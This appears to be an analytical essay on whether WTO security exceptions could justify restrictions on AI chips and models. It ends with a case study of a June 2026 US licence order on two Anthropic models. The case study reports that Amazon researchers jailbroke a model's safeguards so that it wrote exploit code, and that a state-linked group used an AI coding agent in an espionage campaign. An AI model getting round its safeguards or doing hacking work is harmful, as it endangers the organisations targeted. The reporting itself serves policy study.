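In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under Section 232 of its Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security. Several WTO members complained, and in December 2022 panels ruled on four of the cases together. Third World Network notes that the rate on Turkish steel had been 50 per cent.

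The United States argued that a panel could only record its invocation of Article XXI. The panels disagreed and looked at the evidence, which mostly concerned excess steel production around the world and its effect on American mills. They held that an emergency in international relations must affect those relations at least about as gravely as a war, and that excess capacity did not qualify. On China's complaint, the WTO (2022) concluded that the duties breached American tariff commitments and most-favoured-nation treatment, and that Article XXI(b)(iii) did not justify them.

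*The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a 2019 post on the IELP Blog, argued that the United States could easily show an emergency, since any of its military operations abroad would qualify, but would struggle to connect such an operation with steel tariffs. The panels that later ruled on the tariffs found no emergency, so they never had to consider the connection.

Less than two weeks later, another panel ruled on a US labelling requirement. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020 and the authorities arrested leading democracy activists, the United States responded by ending some of Hong Kong's special treatment. Among other things, it required goods made there to be marked "China" instead of "Hong Kong". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The panel understood an emergency as a situation of the utmost gravity, in effect a breakdown or near-breakdown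 in relations between members. It accepted that the United States and others were seriously concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but found that relations had not deteriorated that far. It concluded that the United States had treated Hong Kong's goods less favourably than those of other members and that the security exception did not excuse this.

| Measure | Emergency? | Plausible connection? | Result |
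|---|---|---|---|
| Russian limits on Ukrainian transit (2019) | yes | yes | justified |
| Saudi pressure that kept beIN from hiring lawyers (2020) | yes | yes | justified |
| Saudi failure to prosecute beoutQ (2020) | yes | no | breach |
| American steel and aluminium duties (2022) | no | not examined | breach |
| American marking rule for Hong Kong goods (2022) | no | not examined | breach |

The threshold seems to have risen between 2019 and 2022. The 2019 standard, "heightened tension or crisis", could describe many relationships between rival powers, but few would meet the later standard of a near-breakdown in relations. The later reports are under appeal to a tribunal that cannot hear them, so a new panel could apply either standard. The stricter one would make it harder for a government to present an AI danger as an emergency.

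### The American case against review

The United States has two main objections to these rulings. It argues that security is a political judgement that governments never gave trade officials the authority to make, and that litigating it is pointless because, in the words of its March 2026 proposal, "no Member would or should be expected to withdraw a measure" that it considers necessary for its security.

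Events after the steel ruling support the second argument. Reuters' *WTO rules against Donald Trump's metal tariffs in challenge brought by China* reports that Washington immediately criticised the judgment. The US trade representative's office said it would not "stand idly by" while Chinese overcapacity threatened its metal industries and its national security. The Cato Institute paper, which opposes Washington's position, counts four successive administrations that held it, two from each party. A government that sincerely believed its AI restriction was preventing mass deaths would be even less likely to give way to a WTO panel.

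Panels also have limited access to the facts. Russia relied on Article XXI(a), which lets governments withhold sensitive security information, to avoid describing the conflict. The panel could still decide because the conflict was public knowledge. If the evidence for an AI danger consisted of classified tests, a panel might have to choose between trusting the government and ruling against it without seeing the evidence.

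The main objection to the US position is that a self-judging clause would let any member escape any rule. The Cato Institute paper argues that the drafters would have had no reason to list the circumstances if each government could decide for itself whether they existed. The United States could reply that the list still binds a government that acts honestly, just as many international obligations bind states without a court to enforce them. But that reply relies on governments restraining themselves, and the dispute arose because they had become less restrained. Review has also been less intrusive than the American objection suggests. A government facing a real conflict has had to show very little, and the panels that ruled against the United States considered whether an emergency existed but did not rank its security interests or test whether its tariffs worked.

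### Proposals to end review

The United States has proposed settling this question with an authoritative interpretation, a formal decision by WTO members about what a treaty means. Adoption requires the support of three quarters of the members, or 125 of the 166, and the interpretation would bind future panels. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, a post on the IELP Blog, compares two versions of the proposal.

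In December 2024, under President Biden, the United States proposed replacing review of security claims with non-violation claims. In a non-violation claim, a member argues that a measure, even if legal, deprives it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement. If it wins, the other government may keep the measure but should offer compensation. The American delegate told Australia something similar in 1947.

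The Trump administration's March 2026 proposal explains in more detail how review would end. Each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances is present. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. The proposal's passage on security does not mention non-violation claims, so the blog post asks whether the administration still regards them as the proper remedy.

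A non-violation claim might be of little use against measure A, the export licence for chips. Complainants have usually argued that a new policy undermined a tariff cut, which is a promise about access to the market of the country that made it. A country that cannot buy chips has lost access to a product rather than to a market, so it would have to identify a promise that led it to expect a supply. The United States could also argue that nobody had reason to expect unrestricted sales, because it has controlled exports of strategic goods since the 1940s. The claim would suit measure C, the ban on a foreign model, much better if the importing country had opened the relevant service sector.

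Before the proposals appeared, five other members (Australia, Brazil, China, the EU and Japan) had argued in the Russian case that a panel could review a security claim. Maruyama and Wolff, both former American trade officials, describe the disagreement between the two camps as "unresolvable". They add that by 2023 the United States had hinted at non-violation claims without explaining how they would work, and that members have rarely used such claims.

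Ministers meeting in Yaoundé later in March 2026 did not change the security exceptions, and the General Council's October meeting ended without decisions. Neither outcome prevents panels from following the rulings made since 2019 or the United States from rejecting them.

Maruyama and Wolff propose a compromise in which no tribunal would decide whether a security measure was justified, but any member harmed by it could immediately impose trade restrictions of its own to restore the balance. They accept the American view that only a sovereign state can judge its security, but also the opposing view that an exception is untenable if a government can use it simply by invoking it. Governments would have a reason to make fewer security claims, since each one could bring retaliation. Several members have already done something similar by retaliating against the steel duties without waiting for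 a ruling.

Applied to AI, the compromise would let a government restrict chips or models without proving that a catastrophe was likely, and its trading partners could respond without agreeing that the danger was real. A large economy shut out of the chip market could do enough economic harm to make the exporting government reconsider, but a small one that raised tariffs would mostly hurt its own consumers. The proposal would therefore give the least protection to the countries least able to build their own chips.

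## Does AI risk fit the circumstances listed in the security exception?

Unless WTO members agree to end review of security claims, a government that defends an AI restriction under GATT Article XXI will have to show that one of the circumstances listed there exists. The list in paragraph (b) is exhaustive, according to *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024). The defendant must also name the circumstance it is relying on, as a panel held after the United States first declined to do so in defending its marking rule for Hong Kong goods. A government restricting AI could try to rely on the circumstances covering nuclear materials, military supply, or war and other emergencies. Paragraph (c), on duties under the United Nations Charter, is a separate ground.

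### Nuclear materials

AI chips and models are obviously not fissionable materials, so a government could use paragraph (b)(i) only by analogy.

The argument for the analogy is that the drafters in 1947 let members restrict trade in uranium without a war, an emergency or a military buyer, even though uranium fuels power stations as well as bombs. Advanced chips are in a similar position if AI is as dangerous as some experts fear, because they are a scarce physical input to a technology that might kill millions and are easier to control than the finished product.

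The nuclear heading seems better read as excluding processors, because the drafters named the technology they meant. The negotiators who added fusion materials to the services agreement did not add biological or chemical materials, although governments had already signed treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. If the heading does not cover nerve gas, it is hard to see how it could cover a processor.

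The heading on fissionable materials could still help a defendant in two smaller ways. The panel in Ukraine's case against Russia used the headings on nuclear materials and arms to interpret the word "emergency". A defendant could use the same method to argue that Article XXI covers more than hostile states, since fissionable material is dangerous in anyone's hands. The heading might also apply directly to a very narrow measure, such as a ban on exporting a model built to design uranium enrichment plants. A general-purpose model whose training included some nuclear physics would have a much weaker connection to fissionable materials.

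### What counts as supplying a military?

Paragraph (b)(ii) covers trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", and trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Governments can use it in peacetime, but no panel has ruled on its meaning. Svetlicinii and Su consider it the proper framework for peacetime export controls, though an outdated one.

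A 1925 convention on the arms trade described implements of war as items designed exclusively for warfare, and Svetlicinii and Su conclude that the term leaves out boots, food and medicine. Software written to steer an attack drone might qualify, but an ordinary AI chip or a general-purpose model would not. To restrict those, a government would have to rely on the exception's wording on other goods.

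That wording is meant for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Harold Neff of the US War Department proposed the words "directly or indirectly", but the American delegation voted them down because other countries might abuse them. In Geneva, Australia then asked for an exception for export bans that a country considered necessary to its long-term defence plans. The American delegate objected that one could "restrict almost anything in the world on that ground". As a compromise, the negotiators brought back Neff's words.

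The Australian delegate asked whether a country could refuse to export iron ore if ordinary smelters would use it first but a foreign army would end up with the product. The American delegate answered that the country could refuse if it was convinced that the sale was meant to supply an army "immediately or ultimately". By the same reasoning, selling chips to a commercial data centre would be indirect supply if the sale was meant to provide an army with computing power.

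Svetlicinii and Su derive a "purpose test" from this history. It is not enough that an army could use the goods. The government must show that the trade it restricts has the purpose of supplying a military, and that it had information to that effect when it imposed the restriction. For export controls, they would apply the test in two stages:

- when a government puts a product on its control list, it needs evidence of a possible military use;
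- when it decides on a licence, it needs reason to believe that this particular shipment is likely to supply a military.

No panel has adopted the test, but it follows the text of the exception closely. Measure A, the export licence for chips, would be easier to justify under the test if it examined each buyer than if it refused everyone in a country.

The meaning of "military establishment" is also unclear. In 1947, American law used "National Military Establishment" for a body that included a Research and Development Board, so a state laboratory working on weapons might count. The Australian delegate doubted that the term covered a factory only partly engaged in war production. A private AI developer with a few defence contracts would be a similar borderline case.

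### China's complaint about American chip controls

The dispute closest to measure A is *US–Semiconductors* (WTO dispute DS615). On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips and to make its own (*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, 2023). The rule also limited the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories and covered some foreign products made with American technology.

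China asked for consultations on 12 December, and its request covers services and technologies as well as goods (WTO, *Estados Unidos*, 2022). Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026) sets out the claims.

| Provision | What China alleges against the United States |
|---|---|
| GATT I:1 | it treats exports to other members better than exports to China |
| GATT XI:1 | it restricts exports to China |
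| GATT X:1 | it told some companies to apply for licences before it had published the rule |
| GATT X:3 | it does not administer its rules uniformly, impartially and reasonably |
| Article 2 of the agreement on investment measures | its controls are investment measures that break GATT XI |
| TRIPS 28 | it prevents patent owners from selling or licensing their patents |
| GATS VI | it administers the limits on Americans' activities unreasonably, without a proper review procedure |

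China did not claim that the United States had breached its market access obligations for services, which is consistent with how hard it is to use the GATS against a country's limits on its own service exports.

China says Washington is using security as a cover for economic aims. It counts about 2,800 items on the American control list, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements, and accuses the United States of controlling civilian goods to preserve its technological lead. Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, reports that China also called the controls protectionist. American officials say the controls are meant to slow China's military modernisation and weapons programmes, and to limit its ability to repress human rights.

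The United States agreed to consultations in January 2023, but told China that national security was a political matter "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". It cited the security clauses for goods, services and intellectual property but did not say which heading applied. Pagán (2023), then the American ambassador to the WTO, repeated the position in a letter that let Taiwan join the consultations. The United States refused to let Russia join.

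China expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. It had not requested a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in 2026, so no tribunal has considered the claims. China has put pressure on Washington in other ways. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses. It later eased some of its controls. In June 2026 its commerce ministry was still accusing Washington of abusing export controls "in the name of national security", according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

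China may also have less reason to litigate than it had in 2022. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) reports that the two governments did not discuss chip controls when they met in May. It suggests that Beijing no longer treats removing the controls as a top priority because they push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that China is also extending its own controls by adding 40 products, some in AI, to a list of exports that companies must register in advance. If China won a narrow reading of the security exception, other members could cite it against Chinese controls.

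### Would military supply excuse the chip controls?

Jaffe thinks the whole dispute would be a close call, partly because there are few precedents. When Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences in 1949, GATT members voted on the security exception without deciding whether the licences were discriminatory. In 2019, South Korea challenged Japanese controls on chipmaking chemicals, but it withdrew the complaint in 2023 before any ruling.

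Jaffe expects the United States to have a stronger case under the military supply heading than under the emergency heading. The panel in the Hong Kong dispute noted in passing that the headings on nuclear materials and military supply "do not speak to the magnitude or gravity of the situation". A government relying on military supply would therefore have to show that the trade had the required connection with a military, but not that relations with China had nearly collapsed. Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, despite the controls.

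Under Svetlicinii and Su's test, this evidence came too late for the original rule, because a government must already have its information when it acts. The evidence would support later rules, such as those of December 2024. The United States may have had intelligence reports in 2022, but Article XXI(a) allows it to keep them secret. Svetlicinii and Su expect panels to respond by relying on public information and accepting proof of potential military use, which would make their test a weak constraint on governments.

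In the 1949 dispute, the United States did give an example that would pass the test. An exporter said some ball bearings were for farm machinery, but experts found from their size and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military equipment. The physical features of AI chips reveal less about their intended use, since a developer can use the same processor to train a translation tool or a targeting system. The government would have to rely on what it knew about the buyer.

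China's policy of "military–civil fusion" would help the American case because it encourages private companies to supply the army directly. But if the policy alone were enough, almost any sale to a Chinese technology company would count as military supply, and the drafters rejected a clause that broad. Kentaro Ikeda, a scholar whose approach Jaffe finds persuasive, would have a panel consider how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are, and whether there is military tension with the country imposing the control. On these factors, a government could much more easily justify refusing the most powerful chips to a buyer with known army customers than refusing less powerful ones to a hospital.

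This makes measure A the strongest candidate of the four for the security exception, but only if the government fears what a foreign military would do with AI. An army might use AI to run cyberattacks on power grids or to speed up decisions about nuclear weapons, and either could lead to mass death. If the government instead fears that a foreign company will lose control of its own model, the sale does not supply a military, however large the danger. The government could use both defences, arguing military supply for sales to buyers with army links and relying on the general exceptions for other sales.

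For measure B, the licence for foreign access to a model, the services text refers only to services supplied, directly or indirectly, "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are and monitor what they do, so a panel might expect the government to restrict only suspicious customers. A broader restriction is easier to justify for chips, because a chip maker loses track of its chips after selling them. Svetlicinii and Su add that AI's cybersecurity risks fall outside the military supply heading unless a military uses the technology.

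Measure C, the ban on a foreign model, has little connection with military supply. The text does not require the military to be foreign, and the American drafters also wanted to conserve scarce materials for their own forces. A government could therefore try to use the heading to keep an untrusted model out of its own army's supply chain, but not to stop schools and shops from using it. Measure D, which restricts imports from countries with weak AI rules, would be harder still to defend if it applied to toys.

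### Can a dangerous technology be an emergency in international relations?

The 2022 panels looked for a situation about as grave as war, or a near-breakdown in relations. Kim (2025) reads the rulings as confining the exception to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations, which is slightly stricter than the Hong Kong panel's wording. Rivalry over AI would be hard to fit under either standard. A complainant could point out that the American and Chinese governments held a summit in May 2026.

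Two further parts of the text make the exception hard to apply to a danger with no hostile state behind it. The emergency must be one "in international relations", but an AI system could threaten everyone without turning any government against another. The measure must also be "taken in time of" the emergency, but an AI restriction is supposed to prevent one. In 1947 the American delegate gave the example of controls his country imposed before it entered the Second World War. The example shows that a government may act before it is attacked, although the war had already begun elsewhere.

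Parts of the panel rulings could also help a defendant. The Hong Kong panel refused to say that every emergency must involve defence and military interests. It referred to relations between states "or other participants in international relations", which might include bodies other than governments, though probably not a software company. The panel in Russia's case included "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" in its definition of an emergency. An AI system that shut down banks and power stations across a region could cause such instability, so a government might be able to rely on the exception once the attack had started.

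Pandemics and climate change raise the same question, because both can kill many people without an enemy. Bao (2026), in *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security*, notes that states now describe both as security matters. The best support for this view comes from the UN Security Council, which in 2014 called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. A government could also argue that rising seas threaten its territory, since the panel in Russia's case counted protecting territory among the basic functions of a state.

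However, Bao finds that most attempts to bring such new kinds of security claim under national security exceptions have failed. The WTO examples are the cases the United States lost in 2022, and no panel has ruled on a pandemic or climate change under Article XXI. Governments have had less need to invoke Article XXI for these problems because Article XX covers health and the conservation of natural resources, and Article XI:2 allows temporary export bans to relieve critical shortages of essential products. A complainant would argue that AI accidents likewise belong under Article XX's exception for human life.

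Climate change is closer to AI in its timing than a pandemic is, because governments restrict trade now to avoid much worse harm later. In a pandemic, people are already dying when governments act, so it is easier to argue that they acted in time of an emergency. A government that relied on the climate comparison would also have weaker evidence, because nobody can measure progress towards a loss of control the way scientists measure warming.

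The table separates the dangers a government might have in mind when it restricts AI. The answers are inferences from the treaty text and from rulings on other subjects.

| Feared danger | Military supply | Emergency in international relations |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state's army uses AI | yes, for trade that supplies the army | only if relations are near breakdown |
| Terrorists use a model to make a weapon | probably not | only if it causes a crisis between states |
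| A foreign company loses control of a model | no | not beforehand, perhaps after a major incident |

Terrorists are a difficult case because a small cell is not a military establishment in any ordinary sense. Svetlicinii and Su compare the term to organised armed forces under a responsible command. Saudi Arabia could rely on its fear of terrorism because it had already broken off relations with Qatar. A government worried about an unknown attacker with a downloaded model could not cite such a crisis.

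An accident could become a dispute between states if one government refused to shut down a system that was harming another country. The exception might then cover emergency restrictions on the uncooperative state. It would not cover restrictions that a government wanted to impose a year earlier because it foresaw the danger.

*Security Exceptions Redux*, a post on the IELP Blog, warns that this narrow reading may also lead members to adopt harsher policies, such as ending economic relations, to show that an emergency exists. A government that kept talking to a rival about AI safety would weaken its defence under the exception, because the talks would suggest that relations were still working.

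### Obligations under the United Nations Charter

Paragraph (c) of Article XXI protects action that a member takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" for keeping the peace, whether or not any of these circumstances exists. UN members must carry out Security Council decisions, so a binding resolution that required controls on AI would give a government a defence. A General Assembly resolution, such as the one on safe AI adopted in 2024, would not be enough because it only makes recommendations.

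The best model is Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It requires every state to maintain export controls on related materials, equipment and technology, and to outlaw attempts by such groups to obtain the weapons. A government that licenses exports of a nerve gas ingredient can therefore say it is carrying out a duty. China's chip complaint lists the resolution among the sources of internationally recognised controls.

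Svetlicinii and Su cite Claxton, Nottage and Williams (2020), who argued that Japan could defend its controls on chemical exports to South Korea on the ground that Resolution 1540 required them. South Korea withdrew its complaint, so the argument was not tested.

Resolution 1540 might cover a small part of AI risk. Its definition of related materials includes technology on a state's own control list that could be used to design biological weapons. A government could list a model that gives substantial help with such weapons and argue that requiring an export licence for it implements the resolution. The complainant would reply that the resolution requires only "appropriate" controls and that the government did not have to list the model. The resolution also does not cover models that escape human control.

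No binding Security Council resolution deals specifically with dangerous AI. To adopt one, the Council would first have to find a threat to peace, and any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier developers, and a binding rule would constrain an industry in which they compete. Resolution 1540 was also easier to agree on because treaties already banned or limited the weapons it covered, and there is no such treaty for AI. Agreement is harder still when governments dispute whether a subject concerns security at all. In 2021, for example, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate risks part of the Council's work on preventing conflict.

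### How far should the clause stretch?

The main argument against a generous reading is that a security exception covering AI risk in general could excuse almost anything. Czechoslovakia complained in 1949 that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". *Security Exceptions Redux* similarly points out that nickel, grain, leather shoes or munitions could be strategic goods at different times. Governments already use Article XXI often outside disputes, and Svetlicinii and Su cite a 2023 WTO report in which members used it to justify 108 of their notified trade restrictions, or 15 per cent.

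AI makes the problem worse because armies, hospitals and schools can all use the same model. If potential military use were enough to invoke the exception, a government could restrict nearly every AI product, along with the power equipment and cooling systems that data centres need. Fear of losing control of AI could be used to justify even more restrictions, because it does not depend on who the buyer is.

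Supporters of a wider reading reply that a clause written in 1947 should not leave governments defenceless against dangers its drafters could not have imagined. Bao accepts that applying old treaty terms to new security concerns can be useful, especially when there is no political momentum to amend the treaty, but warns that doing so without limits would let in dubious claims. Svetlicinii and Su, who want a strict purpose test, also say the military supply heading is becoming obsolete because it does not reflect newer threats.

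The reply is weaker than it sounds, because a danger outside Article XXI may still fall under the general exceptions in Article XX. Svetlicinii and Su suggest using those exceptions to justify export controls that protect human rights. Bao finds that WTO tribunals have taken energy security seriously when governments raised it under the general exceptions, and have been more permissive when the claim was close to traditional defence. A government could likewise raise the military side of an AI danger under Article XX. That would probably be enough to justify measure C, which fits Article XX best.

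The exceptions leave their main gap for measures A and B when the government fears an accident abroad. Without a military buyer or a crisis, Article XXI does not fit, and Article XX is hard to satisfy if domestic companies can buy the same chips and use the same models freely. A government could close much of this gap by requiring its own developers to obtain the same licence on the same terms. The measure would then be harder to call a security restriction aimed at foreigners, but much easier to defend as a way of protecting human life.

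## Would the June 2026 controls on two frontier models have survived a challenge?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first real case of measure B, the licence for foreign access to a frontier model. The controls ended after 18 days, and no WTO member appears to have brought a case over them. Their facts can still be used to test the exceptions, but everything below about how a panel would rule is inference.

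### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations that use it to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

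Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned on the afternoon of 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

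| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | the public | selected partners |
| 12–26 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26–30 June | no customers | approved American organisations |
| from 1 July | the public, worldwide | approved American organisations, with talks on adding others |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 licence. He reserved the right to adjust the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

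### What each side said

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. He did not explain why this restriction was necessary.

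David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to jailbreak Fable 5 to reach the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the flaw. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

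Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. In the company's later tests, every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but other testers could check it. The company also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard.

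More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Other critics focused on how officials had made the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons and did not explain why it singled out one company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

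Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's legal position, calling its authority plausible and the facts murky. It is still disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export" under American law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a stretch, because the user receives answers but not the model's weights or code.

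### Did the order break a trade rule?

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. The loss hurt the EU but probably did not breach GATS, which barely covers a member's limits on its own service exports. If the EU had complained, it would have had to find a European service supplier that the order hurt, such as a security firm that uses Fable or Mythos to protect American clients.

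The firm could not easily claim a breach of most-favoured-nation treatment, because the order shut out every foreign country alike. Its better claim would be national treatment, since its American rivals needed no licence. That claim would work only in a service sector that the United States had opened. The United States could answer that a European firm's American subsidiary counts as American, and that nobody had access in the first two weeks. In practice, American firms had an advantage only from 26 June, when some of them got Mythos 5 back. The EU would reply that the letter discriminated on its face from the first day, and that Anthropic, not the government, decided to cut off Americans too.

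The EU could also try GATT Article XI:1, which forbids export licences for goods. The order applied to any "export" of the models, so as written it covered downloadable weights. However, Anthropic does not sell the weights, and a panel would first have to decide that weights are goods. The EU might cite Commerce's view that access is an export, but a government's domestic classification does not bind a panel. Article XI:1 would not help foreign employees in California in any case, because it protects products destined for another member's territory.

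A claim about secrecy might be simpler. GATS requires members to publish measures of general application that affect trade in services. The United States would argue that a letter to one company is not a measure of general application, and the EU would reply that the letter applied to every foreigner in the world. All these claims are uncertain, and if they all failed, the United States would not need an exception.

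### Morals, public order and human life

If the panel did find a breach, a public morals defence would look weak. Lutnick presented the order as a security measure, and the 2026 panel on American clean-energy tax credits refused to treat security concerns as moral ones. A complainant could also argue that the order was part of a feud. In early 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to let it use the models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order by writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Sacks denied that the order and the feud were connected.

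The GATS clause on public order fits the facts better, since Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. An attack on banks or power grids would threaten a fundamental interest of society. But the clause requires a genuine threat, and the jailbreak demonstration showed only capabilities that cheaper models already had.

A defence based on protecting human life would need a longer chain of evidence, linking the jailbreak to a successful attack and the attack to deaths. No official publicly claimed that the models threatened a catastrophe, so the United States would have to build this argument after the event, as Colombia did with its tariff on clothes.

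The United States would have some good evidence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The United States could also quote Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. The evidence of danger is strong for Mythos 5, which few people could use, but weak for Fable 5, which hundreds of millions could use.

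### Was it necessary to cut off allies?

Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, so the order's additional effect was mostly on customers in friendly countries. Commerce had also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it "without precedent" to require a licence for every foreigner in the world on these grounds.

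The best American answer is that access could be diverted. A hostile intelligence service could open an account through a company in Europe or Singapore, which blocking Chinese addresses would not prevent. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models by sending them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. The risk of diversion could explain why the order covered Canadians and Germans, but the government would still have to show that it had considered narrower options.

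| Alternative | Evidence that it was available | Likely American reply |
|---|---|---|
| A licence only for countries of concern | The regulation Commerce cited is limited in this way | Hostile users can hide behind accounts elsewhere |
| Exempting trusted partners | Commerce did this on 26 June | Officials needed two weeks to arrange it |
| A better filter on Fable 5 | Anthropic trained one that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases | It did not exist on 12 June, and Anthropic had refused to act |

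Commerce's own later decisions would be the complainant's strongest evidence, because they show that officials accepted exemptions and a better filter within three weeks. The United States could argue that the same decisions show it behaved as a cautious government should, acting on incomplete information, gathering more and quickly withdrawing the order.

The EU would gain little by arguing that the US should have talked to Anthropic for longer than 90 minutes, because negotiations do not count as an alternative measure. The outcome would probably depend on whether an alternative must be ready on the day a government acts or may take a few weeks to build, and no ruling has decided this for an emergency order. Either way, the order on Fable 5 looks harder to justify than the one on Mythos 5.

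### The chapeau

Under the order, an American criminal could use Fable 5 but a German hospital could not. The government could point out that it first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and turned to a rule about foreigners because that was the power Commerce had. This explains the discrimination but may not justify it. The limits of American export law have nothing to do with the danger of hacking, just as the Mercosur ruling that Brazil cited had nothing to do with the danger of waste tyres.

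The exemption of 26 June would further weaken the defence of the controls because, according to Chatham House, all the trusted partners were American. A panel would want to know why a British or Japanese power company was a greater risk than an American one. The order also excluded foreign safety institutes, including Britain's, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

Critics complained most that the order singled out Anthropic, but the chapeau would hardly cover that, because Anthropic's main rivals are also American. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. If a panel doubted this, it could take the unequal treatment as evidence that the danger was not the real reason for the order.

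### The security exception

The United States would almost certainly invoke the security exception and deny that a panel could review its claim. If the panel reviewed it anyway, the exception's nuclear heading would plainly not apply.

Lutnick's letter was written with something close to the military supply heading in mind. It named military intelligence users on the day of the order, so the United States would not have to invent a military link later. But very little of the blocked access would have supplied a military. The United States could argue that it may judge for itself how wide a ban it needs to keep a few hostile users out. The EU would reply that suspicion about one buyer could then excuse an embargo on the whole world. No panel has interpreted the heading, so the outcome on this point is very uncertain.

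The United States might do better under the heading for war or other emergency in international relations. In June 2026 it had been through three and a half months of war with Iran, fought alongside Israel, and a temporary ceasefire, according to a 16 June editorial in Dawn. A panel would recognise a war much more easily than an AI emergency. The measure would then need only a plausible connection with the war, and a government at war has good reason to worry about foreign hackers with a powerful new tool.

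Two doubts remain about using a war with Iran to justify the order. Lutnick's letter, as reported, mentioned China and Russia but did not tie the order to any war, and a panel might be wary of a justification first raised in litigation. Panels have also so far accepted only emergencies between the complainant and the defendant. The United States would be the first to rely on a war with one country to restrict people from another, although nothing in the text requires the complainant to be the enemy.

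The undisclosed evidence matters less under the security exceptions than under the general exceptions. Article XXI(a) and its GATS counterpart would let the United States withhold Amazon's report and any intelligence about Chinese access. If a war had established the emergency, the panel would have little need for either, because it would not review necessity. Under the general exceptions, the United States could lose the case by withholding the same evidence. The public record consists largely of Anthropic's own tests, the experts' letter and comments from people such as Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company. She read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

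### Two measures from November

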